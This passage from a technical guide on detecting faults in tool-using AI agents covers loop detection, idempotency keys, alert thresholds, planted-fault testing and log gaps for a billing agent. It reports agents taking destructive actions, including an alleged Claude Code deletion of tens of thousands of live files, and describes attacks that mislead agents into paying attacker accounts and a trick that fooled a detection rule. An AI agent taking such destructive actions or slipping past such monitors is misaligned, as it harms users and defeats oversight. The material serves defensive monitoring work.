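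The definition also flags an agent that is correctly waiting for a slow charge and checking it every minute, because each check returns "pending". The detector can exempt lookups for any operation that the action log lists as in flight, up to the service's longest known delay.

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a loop detector that compares only calls. It hashes each call's tool name and arguments, keeps the latest 20 hashes and catches a loop within three repetitions. The developers added it because agents kept trying to read files that didn't exist, and a limit on the total number of steps was too coarse to catch this.

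Exact matching misses a loop whose arguments change slightly. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measures how similar two calls are by dividing the number of distinct words they share by the number of distinct words in both combined. Searches for "C-17 overdue invoices 2026" and "C-17 overdue invoices August 2026" share four of five words, so they score 0.8. A call counts as a near-repeat if it uses the same tool as an earlier call and, compared with that call, its arguments score at least 0.8 and its result at least 0.9.

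Ye and colleagues compared this rule with a language model's classification of 7,964 calls. The rule flagged 1,307 of them (16%), and the model classified 99.8% of those as unnecessary. But the model classified 61% of the original, untrained agent's calls as unnecessary. The rule therefore raises few false alarms but misses many unnecessary calls.

The text of the calls alone can't separate a loop from steady work, since 500-dollar charges to C-17 and C-18 look much alike. The detector also needs a sign of progress. *CURA* (2026) reports on 71 failed runs by agents that operate a computer's desktop. Six reached the step limit, and four of those were loops. In three of the loops, the agent reopened the same spreadsheet wizard roughly every 15 steps and switched between menus, macros and scripts in between, so a comparison of neighbouring calls could easily miss the pattern. The two runs that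 weren't loops were still making progress when they reached the limit.

*LocalLSTC* (2026) reports a stall after three consecutive steps with no visible change under the same subgoal. It excludes steps that run commands, because their output can be progress even if the screen stays the same. For the accounts agent, a new effect in the ledger or a changed invoice status would count as progress. Charging forty customers would correctly pass the loop check, because each charge is a new effect, but would exceed the limit on effects.

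### How often agents loop

Chen and colleagues measured loops on CodeGym, a set of tasks that require many rounds of tool calls. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, repeated at least one call with the same result in 29.0% of runs when it had its full history. The share rose to 57.3% when the harness summarised older history to save space.

A further test supports the explanation that the model repeats calls because their record is missing. Chen and colleagues copied 300 summarised histories and removed the record of the latest completed call from each copy. The model immediately repeated that call in 48.8% of samples without the record and 3.3% with it. This is a reason for the harness to keep a short list of recent writes in the conversation, though it won't end all loops, given the 29.0% above.

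Runs with a loop also failed more often, at an average rate of 59.5% across six models, compared with 33.4% for runs without one. Hard tasks may cause both loops and failures, so stopping the loop wouldn't necessarily make the run succeed.

Needless calls seem to be more common than strict loops. Ye and colleagues studied 221 runs by two Qwen3.5 models on GAIA, a benchmark of research questions. A judging model classed a call as removable if deleting it or merging it with a neighbouring call would lose no evidence for the answer. By this measure, 82.8% of runs had at least one removable call, and 68.0% of all calls were removable. The judging model had the benefit of hindsight, whereas an agent can't know in advance which searches will find nothing. Both studies relied largely on small open models and neither involved billing, so the exact rates may not apply to an accounts agent.

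Developers can find some loops before running the agent. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that searches an agent's source code for loops with no effective limit. It reported 74 in 6,549 projects, and manual review confirmed 68, in 47 projects. That is under 1% of projects, but the tool can find only loops that are visible in the code. Common agent frameworks let developers set a maximum number of turns, but developers sometimes leave it out or apply it to the wrong part of the program. In one project, the exit command ended the inner loop over tool calls but not the outer loop that called the model again.

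### Which excess an idempotency key suppresses

Assuming that the billing service honours keys and still holds them, the number of charges depends on what the loop does to the key:

| Ten calls by the agent | New effects |
|---|---|
| The same charge with one key | One |
| The same charge with a new key each time | Ten |
| Ten customers, each with a separate key | Ten |
| The same read | None, with or without a key |

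Keys computed from the call fall between the first two rows. *Agent-First Tool API* computes the key from selected input fields and returns the stored result for 24 hours by default. During that time, a loop that rewords only the other fields has no further effect, but changing a selected field produces a new key and the call runs again. Mansoor and colleagues include a time bucket in the key, so a loop gets a new key whenever a new bucket starts. With five-minute buckets, a loop that sends the charge every ten seconds for an hour makes 360 calls and 12 or 13 charges.

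Even when an idempotency key prevents every extra charge, the loop continues and the company still pays for the model's time. Chen and colleagues tested a blocker that refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result. Qwen3-8B proposed a repeated call in 71.3% of tasks with the blocker and 69.8% without it. A message to the model may work better. In *RADAgent* (2026), a system for genetic sequencing data, the harness detected repeated calls and sent the model a message telling it to write its summary. This ended the loop in 12 of 14 cases, but 14 cases are too few to generalise from. If a message fails once or twice, the harness should stop the run and ask a person.

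### Setting a threshold from past runs

When nobody has stated how many writes a task needs, the company can estimate a limit from its action log. It collects past runs of the same type of task, removes any with loops or other faults, and counts the writes in each remaining run. It then sets the limit high enough that only a tolerable share of ordinary runs would reach it.

Suppose ordinary tasks make 4 writes on average. If each write happens independently and at a steady rate, the counts follow a Poisson distribution:

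*P(k writes) = e⁻⁴ × 4ᵏ / k!*

Adding this up for every *k* from 12 upwards gives 0.09%, so an alert at 12 writes would raise about 9 false alarms per 10,000 tasks.

Real counts are usually more spread out. Some tasks are much larger than others, and one failed call often leads to several more. In a Poisson distribution the variance equals the mean, so it leaves no room for either effect. The table keeps the average at 4 and changes only the spread (the negative binomial is a standard distribution for counts that vary more than Poisson counts):

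| Writes in ordinary tasks | Tasks with 12 or more | False alarms per 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson, variance 4 | 0.09% | 9 |
| Negative binomial, variance 12 | 3.9% | 385 |
| Nine in ten tasks average 3, one in ten averages 13 | 6.5% | About 650 |

Under the negative binomial, the threshold would have to rise from 12 to 23 to bring false alarms back below 9, and an agent could then make 22 writes unnoticed. For the mixture in the last row, separate thresholds work much better. Alerting at 10 writes for the small tasks and at 26 for the large ones would give each group a false alarm rate of about 0.1%.

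The gap can be just as large in practice. Ye and colleagues retrained their agents to make fewer calls, and more than half of the reduction came from runs that had previously reached the limit of 20 calls. This implies that at least roughly a tenth of the original runs had reached the limit. If the number of calls per run followed a Poisson distribution with the same average of 8.26, about 0.04% of runs would reach 20.

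A company can avoid choosing a distribution by using the largest count among *n* past runs as its threshold. If new tasks resemble the old ones, an ordinary run exceeds that count with probability at most 1/(*n* + 1). A hundred past runs therefore support a false alarm rate of about 1%, and a rate of 9 in 10,000 requires at least 1,110. The company should recalculate the threshold after changing the model or the tools. It should also keep checking past runs for faults, because otherwise a growing number of loops will gradually raise the threshold.

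### What it costs to stop a run early

A fixed limit, such as 50 turns per task, is easy to enforce but doesn't account for a task's difficulty. *Scrouting* (2026) applied that limit to 266 programming tasks. GPT-5.2 reached it in 36.5% of runs, Claude Opus 4.6 in 17.3% and Kimi K2.5 in 48%. The harness then submitted the agent's work so far, which was correct in 33 of GPT-5.2's runs and 24 of Claude's. Discarding that work would have reduced GPT-5.2's success rate from 52% to 40% and Claude's from 59% to 50%.

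An accounts agent that is stopped after making 20 of 40 legitimate charges has no finished work to submit. The harness should instead pause the agent and show a person which charges are complete, so that the task can resume without repeating them.

If there are several budgets, checking which one stops runs is useful. *Scrouting* also limited each attempt to two dollars, and only five runs reached that limit. *CodeClash* (2025) found the same pattern with limits of 30 turns and one dollar. Cost is still worth tracking for reads because the model processes the earlier conversation again on each turn. In the coding runs analysed in *TurnCost* (2026), cost grew with the number of turns to the power of 1.23, so a run with twice as many turns cost about 2.3 times as much.

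Budgets based on past runs can save money with little loss of completed work. *More with Less* tested three models on programming tasks, limiting each run to the 75th percentile of turns used in unrestricted runs. Costs fell by 24% to 68%, with little effect on the number of tasks solved. *EET* (2026) uses experience from earlier tasks to decide when to end a run. With GPT-5-mini in three different agents, it cut costs by 19% to 55%, and the agents solved at least as many tasks as before.

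Other methods try to predict during a run whether it will fail. *BAGEN* (2026) stopped a run when the model judged the task impossible within its budget. This saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) predicts failure from the model's internal activity and lets the user choose what share of the runs that would have succeeded must be allowed to finish. At the paper's 90% target, a company accepts losing up to one in ten of those runs.

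These predictions may depend mostly on recognising hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) compared successful and failed attempts at the same task by the same agent. Its score is the probability that a monitor ranks a failed run as riskier than a successful one, so guessing scores 0.5. Early monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55, but stopping early became worthwhile only at about 0.84 to 0.93. Until monitors improve, it seems safer to use learned thresholds to request a review and to reserve automatic stops for clear loops and for limits that a person has set.

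### One command with thousands of effects

Counting calls fails when a single call can change thousands of things. In September 2026, a developer claimed on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* described the deletion as alleged, and the developer's post has since disappeared. Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

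According to the developer, the agent had to update a mirror, a separate copy of the project used for testing. The existing script couldn't do this, so the agent wrote another to delete the old copy. The copy contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary folders in Windows but point to another place on the disk. The new script followed them into the live project and deleted the files there. Its log recorded 55,550 deletions, 7,332 of them in the old copy.

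None of the published accounts gives the number of tool calls. Antipov describes the agent running one cleanup script, so a single call probably did all the deleting, after one or more calls to write the script. If so, an alert at 12 writes would not have fired. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a similar accident, in which one cleanup step after a test deleted a developer's home directory.

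The detector should count files, messages or database rows instead, and a limit has to apply while the command is still running. Suppose the file system had paused the script after 10,000 deletions, more than enough to delete a copy of 7,332 files. At the reported average speed, the script would have reached that limit in about 19 seconds, and at least 38,218 of the live files would have survived.

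A preview of the command is less reliable. It would have exposed the mistake only if it had followed the junctions and listed 55,550 files. If it had treated them as ordinary links and skipped them, it would have listed the expected 7,332, and a person might well have approved the deletion.

Reads also need a limit on the number of records returned, because a single database query can return every customer's record and still count as only one call.

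## Testing the detector and finding what it misses

A detector that raises no alerts for a week may have had nothing to find, or it may have stopped working. Random checks are a slow way to tell which, because a sample is unlikely to include a rare fault. It's much quicker to plant known faults in a copy of the system and count how many the detector finds.

### Planting known faults

The copy needs its own harness, action log, permission system and key store. It also needs two simulated billing services, one of which stands in for production. It should contain no real credentials, because a planted fault could otherwise charge a real card.

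The test then has six steps:

1. Set up a separate record of true effects that neither the harness nor the detector can read or change. Xu's study kept one. Without it, the test would compare the detector with its own evidence.
2. Choose faults of each kind, and pair each one with a harmless case that looks similar.
3. Trigger each fault in the harness, the network or the service. Asking the model to make a mistake is unreliable, because it may not make one.
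4. Confirm from the separate record that each fault took place.
5. Wait until all delayed effects have finished, then compare the alerts with the true effects.
6. Calculate the detection and false-alarm rates for each kind of fault.

For INV-204, the pairs could look like this:

| Kind of fault | Planted fault | Similar harmless case |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated effect | The network delivers a charge without a key twice | The same redelivery, with a key that the service honours |
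| Unauthorised call | The amount changes from 500 to 900 dollars after the approval | A second grant covers the 900-dollar charge |
| Wrong environment | A rehearsal uses the credential for the stand-in production copy | The clerk asked for the production charge |
| Too many calls | The agent bills forty customers instead of one | A monthly run that should bill forty customers |
| Missing record | The log loses an entry after the service charges the card | The entry arrives a few seconds late |

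A test can score the detector wrongly if a fault occurs at the wrong point. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), which tests how agents cope with different tool interfaces, defines a lost response as five events in order: the service accepts the request, starts work, commits the effect, generates a response and loses it. If the test dropped the connection before the commit, there would be no charge to find, and the test would wrongly record a miss.

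Xu couldn't confirm 11 of 100 planted cases of tampering and left them out of the total, so the reported detection rate was 100% (89 of 89). Counting them as misses would have lowered it to 89%. Step 4 prevents this kind of error. Li avoided a related problem in LIMBO by moving the planted fault to the next matching call if the agent's first call was malformed and the service would have rejected it anyway.

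### Cases that look identical to the agent

After a redelivery, the agent and the harness receive the same single receipt as after an ordinary charge. The test should therefore include two versions of the INV-204 charge, one that takes effect once and one that takes effect twice.

A detector that reads only the agent's and the harness's records cannot distinguish the two versions. If it flags 30% of the faulty runs, it will also flag about 30% of the harmless ones, so it does no better than chance. A detector that also reads the effect ledger can separate them. The pair tests whether the detector uses that ledger, and LIMBO includes such pairs for the same reason. A test with only the faulty version would give a perfect score to a detector that flagged everything.

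Legitimate and attacked runs can also differ in where an argument came from. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) describe two banking runs with the same three calls: read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money. The payee's account number appears in the transaction history in the legitimate run, but only in an email in the attacked one. The transfer looks ordinary in both, so they used a rule that flags a transfer if the payee has never appeared in the account's records.

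An attacker could fool the rule by adding one line that looked like an address book entry. In testing, that line made the rule pass 94% of 403 transfers that it had previously flagged. The trick worked on none of them under a stricter rule, which accepted an account number only if it came from a lookup the agent had actually made. Without the added line, the two rules gave identical results on every run. A test therefore needs to include attempts to deceive the detector, because otherwise a weak rule can get the same results as a sound one.

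### Reporting results by fault and by rule

An overall score can hide a detector's complete failure on one type of error. If a test includes 380 planted repeat charges and 20 planted wrong-environment calls, a detector that finds all the repeat charges and none of the wrong-environment calls scores 95%.

Results for each rule are also useful. One check in Shavit's audit looks for calls that would unlock a serious administrative action, but it never fired on a malicious call in the evaluation, so the good overall results don't show whether it works. A rule that never fires may also contain a bug, which is a good reason to plant, for each rule, at least one fault that only that rule should catch.

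Planted faults and labelled runs can also expose bugs that make a detector look worse than it is. Kekatos and colleagues' software treated the letters "ack" in a tool's name as a sign of approval, but they also appear in the names of unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack. Fixing this and a similar error raised detection of successful attacks from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered false alarms from 31.7% to 29.3%.

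Some calls will lack the information needed to judge them. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) counts these as "undecidable", separately from calls that comply with a rule or break it. A charge with no grant ID should go in this group, because if the detector passed such charges by default, losing the grant IDs would make its results look better.

### What zero misses establish

Suppose that the detector finds all 300 planted faults. If it misses each fault independently with probability *m*, the probability of no misses is (1 − *m*)³⁰⁰. The highest miss rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies:

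*(1 − m)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%*

So the detector could still miss one fault in every hundred or so. A perfect score on a smaller test leaves room for a much higher rate:

| Planted faults, with none missed | Highest miss rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the company divides 300 faults equally among five kinds, it has 60 of each, so the limit for each kind is about 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 300 faults of each kind. A single miss in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

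Medical researchers have the same problem when no patient in a trial suffers a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the rule of three, which puts the upper limit on the side effect's rate at 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of patients and is more than 30. It also raises the question of how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. For a detector, the equivalent question is whether the separate record captured every effect.

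The calculation assumes that the planted faults are independent and resemble real ones. Repeating the same case adds little, because ordinary code usually gives the same answer each time. Xu's check for tampering raised no false alarms in 1,000 clean trials, but those trials reused only six constructed cases. With no false alarms, 1,000 independent trials would put the false-alarm rate below 0.3%, whereas six independent cases would be compatible with a rate as high as 39%.

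Xu discusses the same weakness in the study's main results. A trial-by-trial comparison of the full system with the simplest version after lost or delayed responses gives a p-value of about 8 × 10⁻²⁰ for the difference in repeated effects, adjusted for the number of comparisons. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no difference.) A rough calculation based on separate cases gives about 0.008, without that adjustment. To get the most from 300 faults, the company should vary the customers, wording, timing and tools instead of running ten cases thirty times each.

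### Why most alerts can be false

A detector can do well in such a test and still be useless in practice, because bad calls are much rarer among real calls than in the test. Suppose an organisation's agents make a million calls a day, 100 of which are bad. A detector that catches 95% of bad calls finds 95. If it also flags 0.5% of the 999,900 good calls, it raises about 5,000 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alerts are correct.

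In general, if *b* is the share of calls that are bad, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate:

*share of alerts that are right = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)*

| False-alarm rate | Bad calls flagged | Good calls flagged | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 95 | About 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 0.05% | 95 | About 500 | 16% |
| 0.005% | 95 | About 50 | 66% |
| 0.001% | 95 | About 10 | 90% |

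Catching more bad calls barely raises the share of alerts that are correct. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, even perfect detection raises it only from 1.9% to 2.0%. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) made this argument about software that detects intruders in computer networks, and concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor.

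At two minutes per alert, 5,000 alerts a day would take about 170 hours of work, so staff would probably start ignoring them. At a false-alarm rate of 0.001%, they would have about 105 alerts a day, which would take three and a half hours. Even that rate isn't low enough if bad calls are very rare. With one bad call a day instead of 100, fewer than one alert in ten would identify a bad call.

Low false-alarm rates are also hard to verify. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below 0.001% takes about 300,000 independent harmless calls with no false alarms. The company could replay a day of its real log and have someone check every alert, since a good detector should raise few enough alerts to make this practical.

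### Exact rules and judgements of meaning

Exact rules are the most likely to reach such low rates. Ordinary code can check for two charges under one operation ID, an old key with a new fingerprint, or a second use of a single-use grant. If the records are right, a harmless call doesn't break these rules by chance.

False alarms then come mainly from faulty records or bugs, which someone can find and fix. For example, code that converts every amount to cents by multiplying by 100 will be wrong for Japanese yen, which have no cents. It might raise a thousand false alarms in one morning, all with the same cause. A false-alarm rate of 0.001% is a reasonable target for exact rules, but none of the studies covered here measured a rate that low.

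The rules also depend on what the logs record. Kekatos and colleagues applied five general rules, such as "no payment without an earlier approval", to recorded runs by GPT-4o on AgentDojo. As mentioned earlier, this monitor flagged 29.3% of harmless runs because the logs lacked approvals. On the banking tasks, replacing the general payment rule with the rule about unknown payees lowered false alarms from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, but it also lowered detection of successful attacks from 79% to 70%. The false alarm rates come from only 25 harmless runs, but the narrower rule removed 75 false alarms across the 700 harmless banking runs by all the recorded models.

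Even 24% is far too high for automatic blocking. A genuine first payment to a new supplier still triggers the rule, and only a grant that names the supplier can show whether the payment is allowed.

Exact rules miss harm that lies in the meaning of a call. Kekatos and colleagues also tried their general rules on R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records that people have labelled safe or unsafe. The rules flagged only 24% of the unsafe records and 16% of the safe ones. Most of the unsafe records involved harms such as leaked private information or dangerous advice, which don't show up in the order of calls.

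A language model or a person can judge meaning, but is likely to raise many more false alarms than exact rules. It makes sense to let exact rules block calls, and to use judgements of meaning to choose which of the remaining calls a person should review. Writes to new recipients are a good place to start, because they are a small fraction of all calls.

### What agent frameworks check by default

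An agent framework may not compare a call's arguments with what the user permitted. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined three sets of public code: LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for agents. All three let a developer choose which tools or actions an agent can use, but none of them, by default, checked whether the values in a particular call were authorised before running it.

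The frameworks can check an argument's form, but this is a much weaker test than checking whether its value is correct. Both "500 dollars" and "900 dollars" are well formed, as are a supplier's account number and an attacker's. Developers can add their own checks or require a person's approval, but they have to remember to do so.

Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the gap with a simulated shop. LangChain's normal process ran a scripted call that changed the shop's payout account to an attacker's. The call stood in for one made by a model that the attacker had misled. ScopeGate, a separate program, blocked the same call because the account wasn't on the operator's approved list. ScopeGate also checks the tool, the amount and whether a required idempotency key is present, and refuses anything its rules don't allow.

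ScopeGate stopped all 48 hand-written attacks and allowed all 10 harmless calls. The 48 attacks aren't a random sample of what attackers might try, so we can't use the rule of three to estimate a general miss rate from them. Ten harmless calls are too few to show much about false alarms, since even a false-alarm rate of 26% would be compatible with this result. Testing found one bug, in an early version that let through an amount with the special value "not a number" because a simple check for amounts above the limit doesn't catch it.

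The audit is a preprint by one independent researcher who also wrote ScopeGate. It excludes Stripe's hosted MCP server and covers only specific versions of public code, so a developer should check the current version of a framework. The quickest way is to plant a fault by approving one amount in the test copy, sending another, and seeing whether the call runs.

### What existing logs contain

Measurements of log coverage come mostly from research benchmarks, not from companies. Kekatos and colleagues counted how often three public sets of agent records contained the information that a detector needs. (STAC is a set of attacks that each build up harm over a series of harmless-looking calls.)

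| Information | AgentDojo | STAC | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit approval | 0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Recipient or payee | 38.8% | 58.4% | 5.8% |
| Object that the call acts on | 36.4% | 34.2% | 47.3% |
| Real time of each call | None | None | None |

AgentDojo's approvals are missing because the user never has a chance to give them. The user sends one message at the start of each run and the agent then works alone, so better logging alone wouldn't have supplied them. In τ-bench, where agents talk with customers and must ask before changing anything, 52.5% of 1,980 runs contained a clear permission before the change. A company that wants approvals in its log therefore has to build a step where someone can give them.

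In Shah and Kathrotia's test with planted faults, ordinary traces in OpenTelemetry's format for AI agents exposed only 23.3% of the faults and led to false alarms in 35% of the harmless runs. The false alarms arose because the traces had no lasting record of approvals, so approved actions looked unapproved.

Nian and colleagues distinguish between how many actions a log covers and how much it records about each one. A log could include every charge but omit the grant ID, so nobody could tell from it whether any charge was authorised. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) gives the example of a tool history that shows an agent sent a message, but not which user request authorised the recipient or who can retract it. A simple measure for a company is the share of its writes logged with every field the rules need.

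### Gaps common to all the methods

Some faults escape even a detector with accurate rules and a full set of fields. There is usually still some sign of them, though often outside the action log:

| Gap | Sign that can still reveal it | Preventive measure |
|---|---|---|
| A general tool, such as a command line, does many things under one log entry | Several effects for one command, or unexpected file changes and connections | Separate, narrow tools for each kind of write |
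| A program uses a credential outside the gateway | An effect at the service with no matching record | Credentials that only the gateway holds |
| The service keeps no effect ledger | Bank statements, returned emails or customers' complaints | A service with a reliable list of effects, or approval before each write |
| Records are false or missing | A break in the numbering, or a mismatch between log and ledger | A protected log that the harness writes before each call |
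| A harmful call is unique, permitted and in the right place | A dispute, or a mismatch with an independent document | Narrower grants and a second source for important facts |
| The alert comes after an irreversible effect | A long gap between the times of the effect and the alert | Checks before sending, or a delay before the effect |

A command such as "run month_end.sh" could charge forty customers and email each of them, but add only one line to the action log. Surapani and colleagues recommend that tools for running code distinguish computation from access to files, networks and other programs. The accounts agent could then add up invoices with a tool that can't connect to anything, and make every charge through create_charge, where the detector can check it.

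Comparing the ledger with the log reveals credentials used outside the gateway, but only after the call has taken effect. At PocketOS, for instance, the volume would already have been gone. It's also worth having the service reject the agent's credential unless the request comes from the gateway's address. To test this, the company can send a charge to the simulated service from another machine and check that the service refuses it.

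If a service has no ledger, the company can sometimes create a partial one. For example, if all the agent's emails go through a mail server that the company controls, that server can keep a copy of each. The copies show what the company sent but not what arrived, so they wouldn't show whether an outside service had delivered an email twice.

Missing records are hard to notice. Nian and colleagues point out that when a log shows no approval step, either nobody gave an approval or nobody recorded it. They suggest writing a marker when each stage starts and ends. A start marker with no end marker would then show that something is missing, as would a jump in record numbers from 40 to 42. Shah and Kathrotia list actions taken through unlogged channels among the open problems.

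Surapani and colleagues warn that an inaccurate tool description can also make the audit trail misrepresent events. If a tool described as "preview charge" charges the card, the harness will record the charge as a read. The company can test each tool against the separate record of effects before using it, and repeat the test whenever the tool or its description changes.

The hardest harmful calls to detect are those that break no rule. Suppose a fraudster sends a convincing invoice for 500 dollars, and the clerk approves one payment to the account it lists. The agent makes one call for the approved amount, in production, under a valid grant. The company loses 500 dollars even though every record is accurate and complete.

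Logging more of the agent's actions wouldn't help here, because the mistake came before the grant. Evidence of it has to come from elsewhere, such as a purchasing system with no matching order or the real supplier asking to be paid. Kekatos and colleagues suggest requiring explicit confirmation before any payment to a new payee. That works best if the person confirms the account with the supplier through a known phone number, since the fraudulent invoice may list a false one.

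Even correct alerts can come too late. Kekatos and colleagues compared the time of the first alert with that of the last harmful call in the 1,931 successful attacks in the GPT-4o recordings. Their general rules first fired before that call in 52.4% of the attacks, at that call in 17.7%, and never in 29.9%. The rules could have stopped the 17.7% only if they ran before the harness sent the call. A nightly job would have found those attacks after the harm was done.

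A short delay can leave time to stop a bad call. For example, the company could hold the agent's emails in an outbox for ten minutes, which is long enough for a slower check to run and, if someone is on duty, for a person to cancel an email. For a write that can't be delayed or undone, the checks have to finish before the call leaves the harness.
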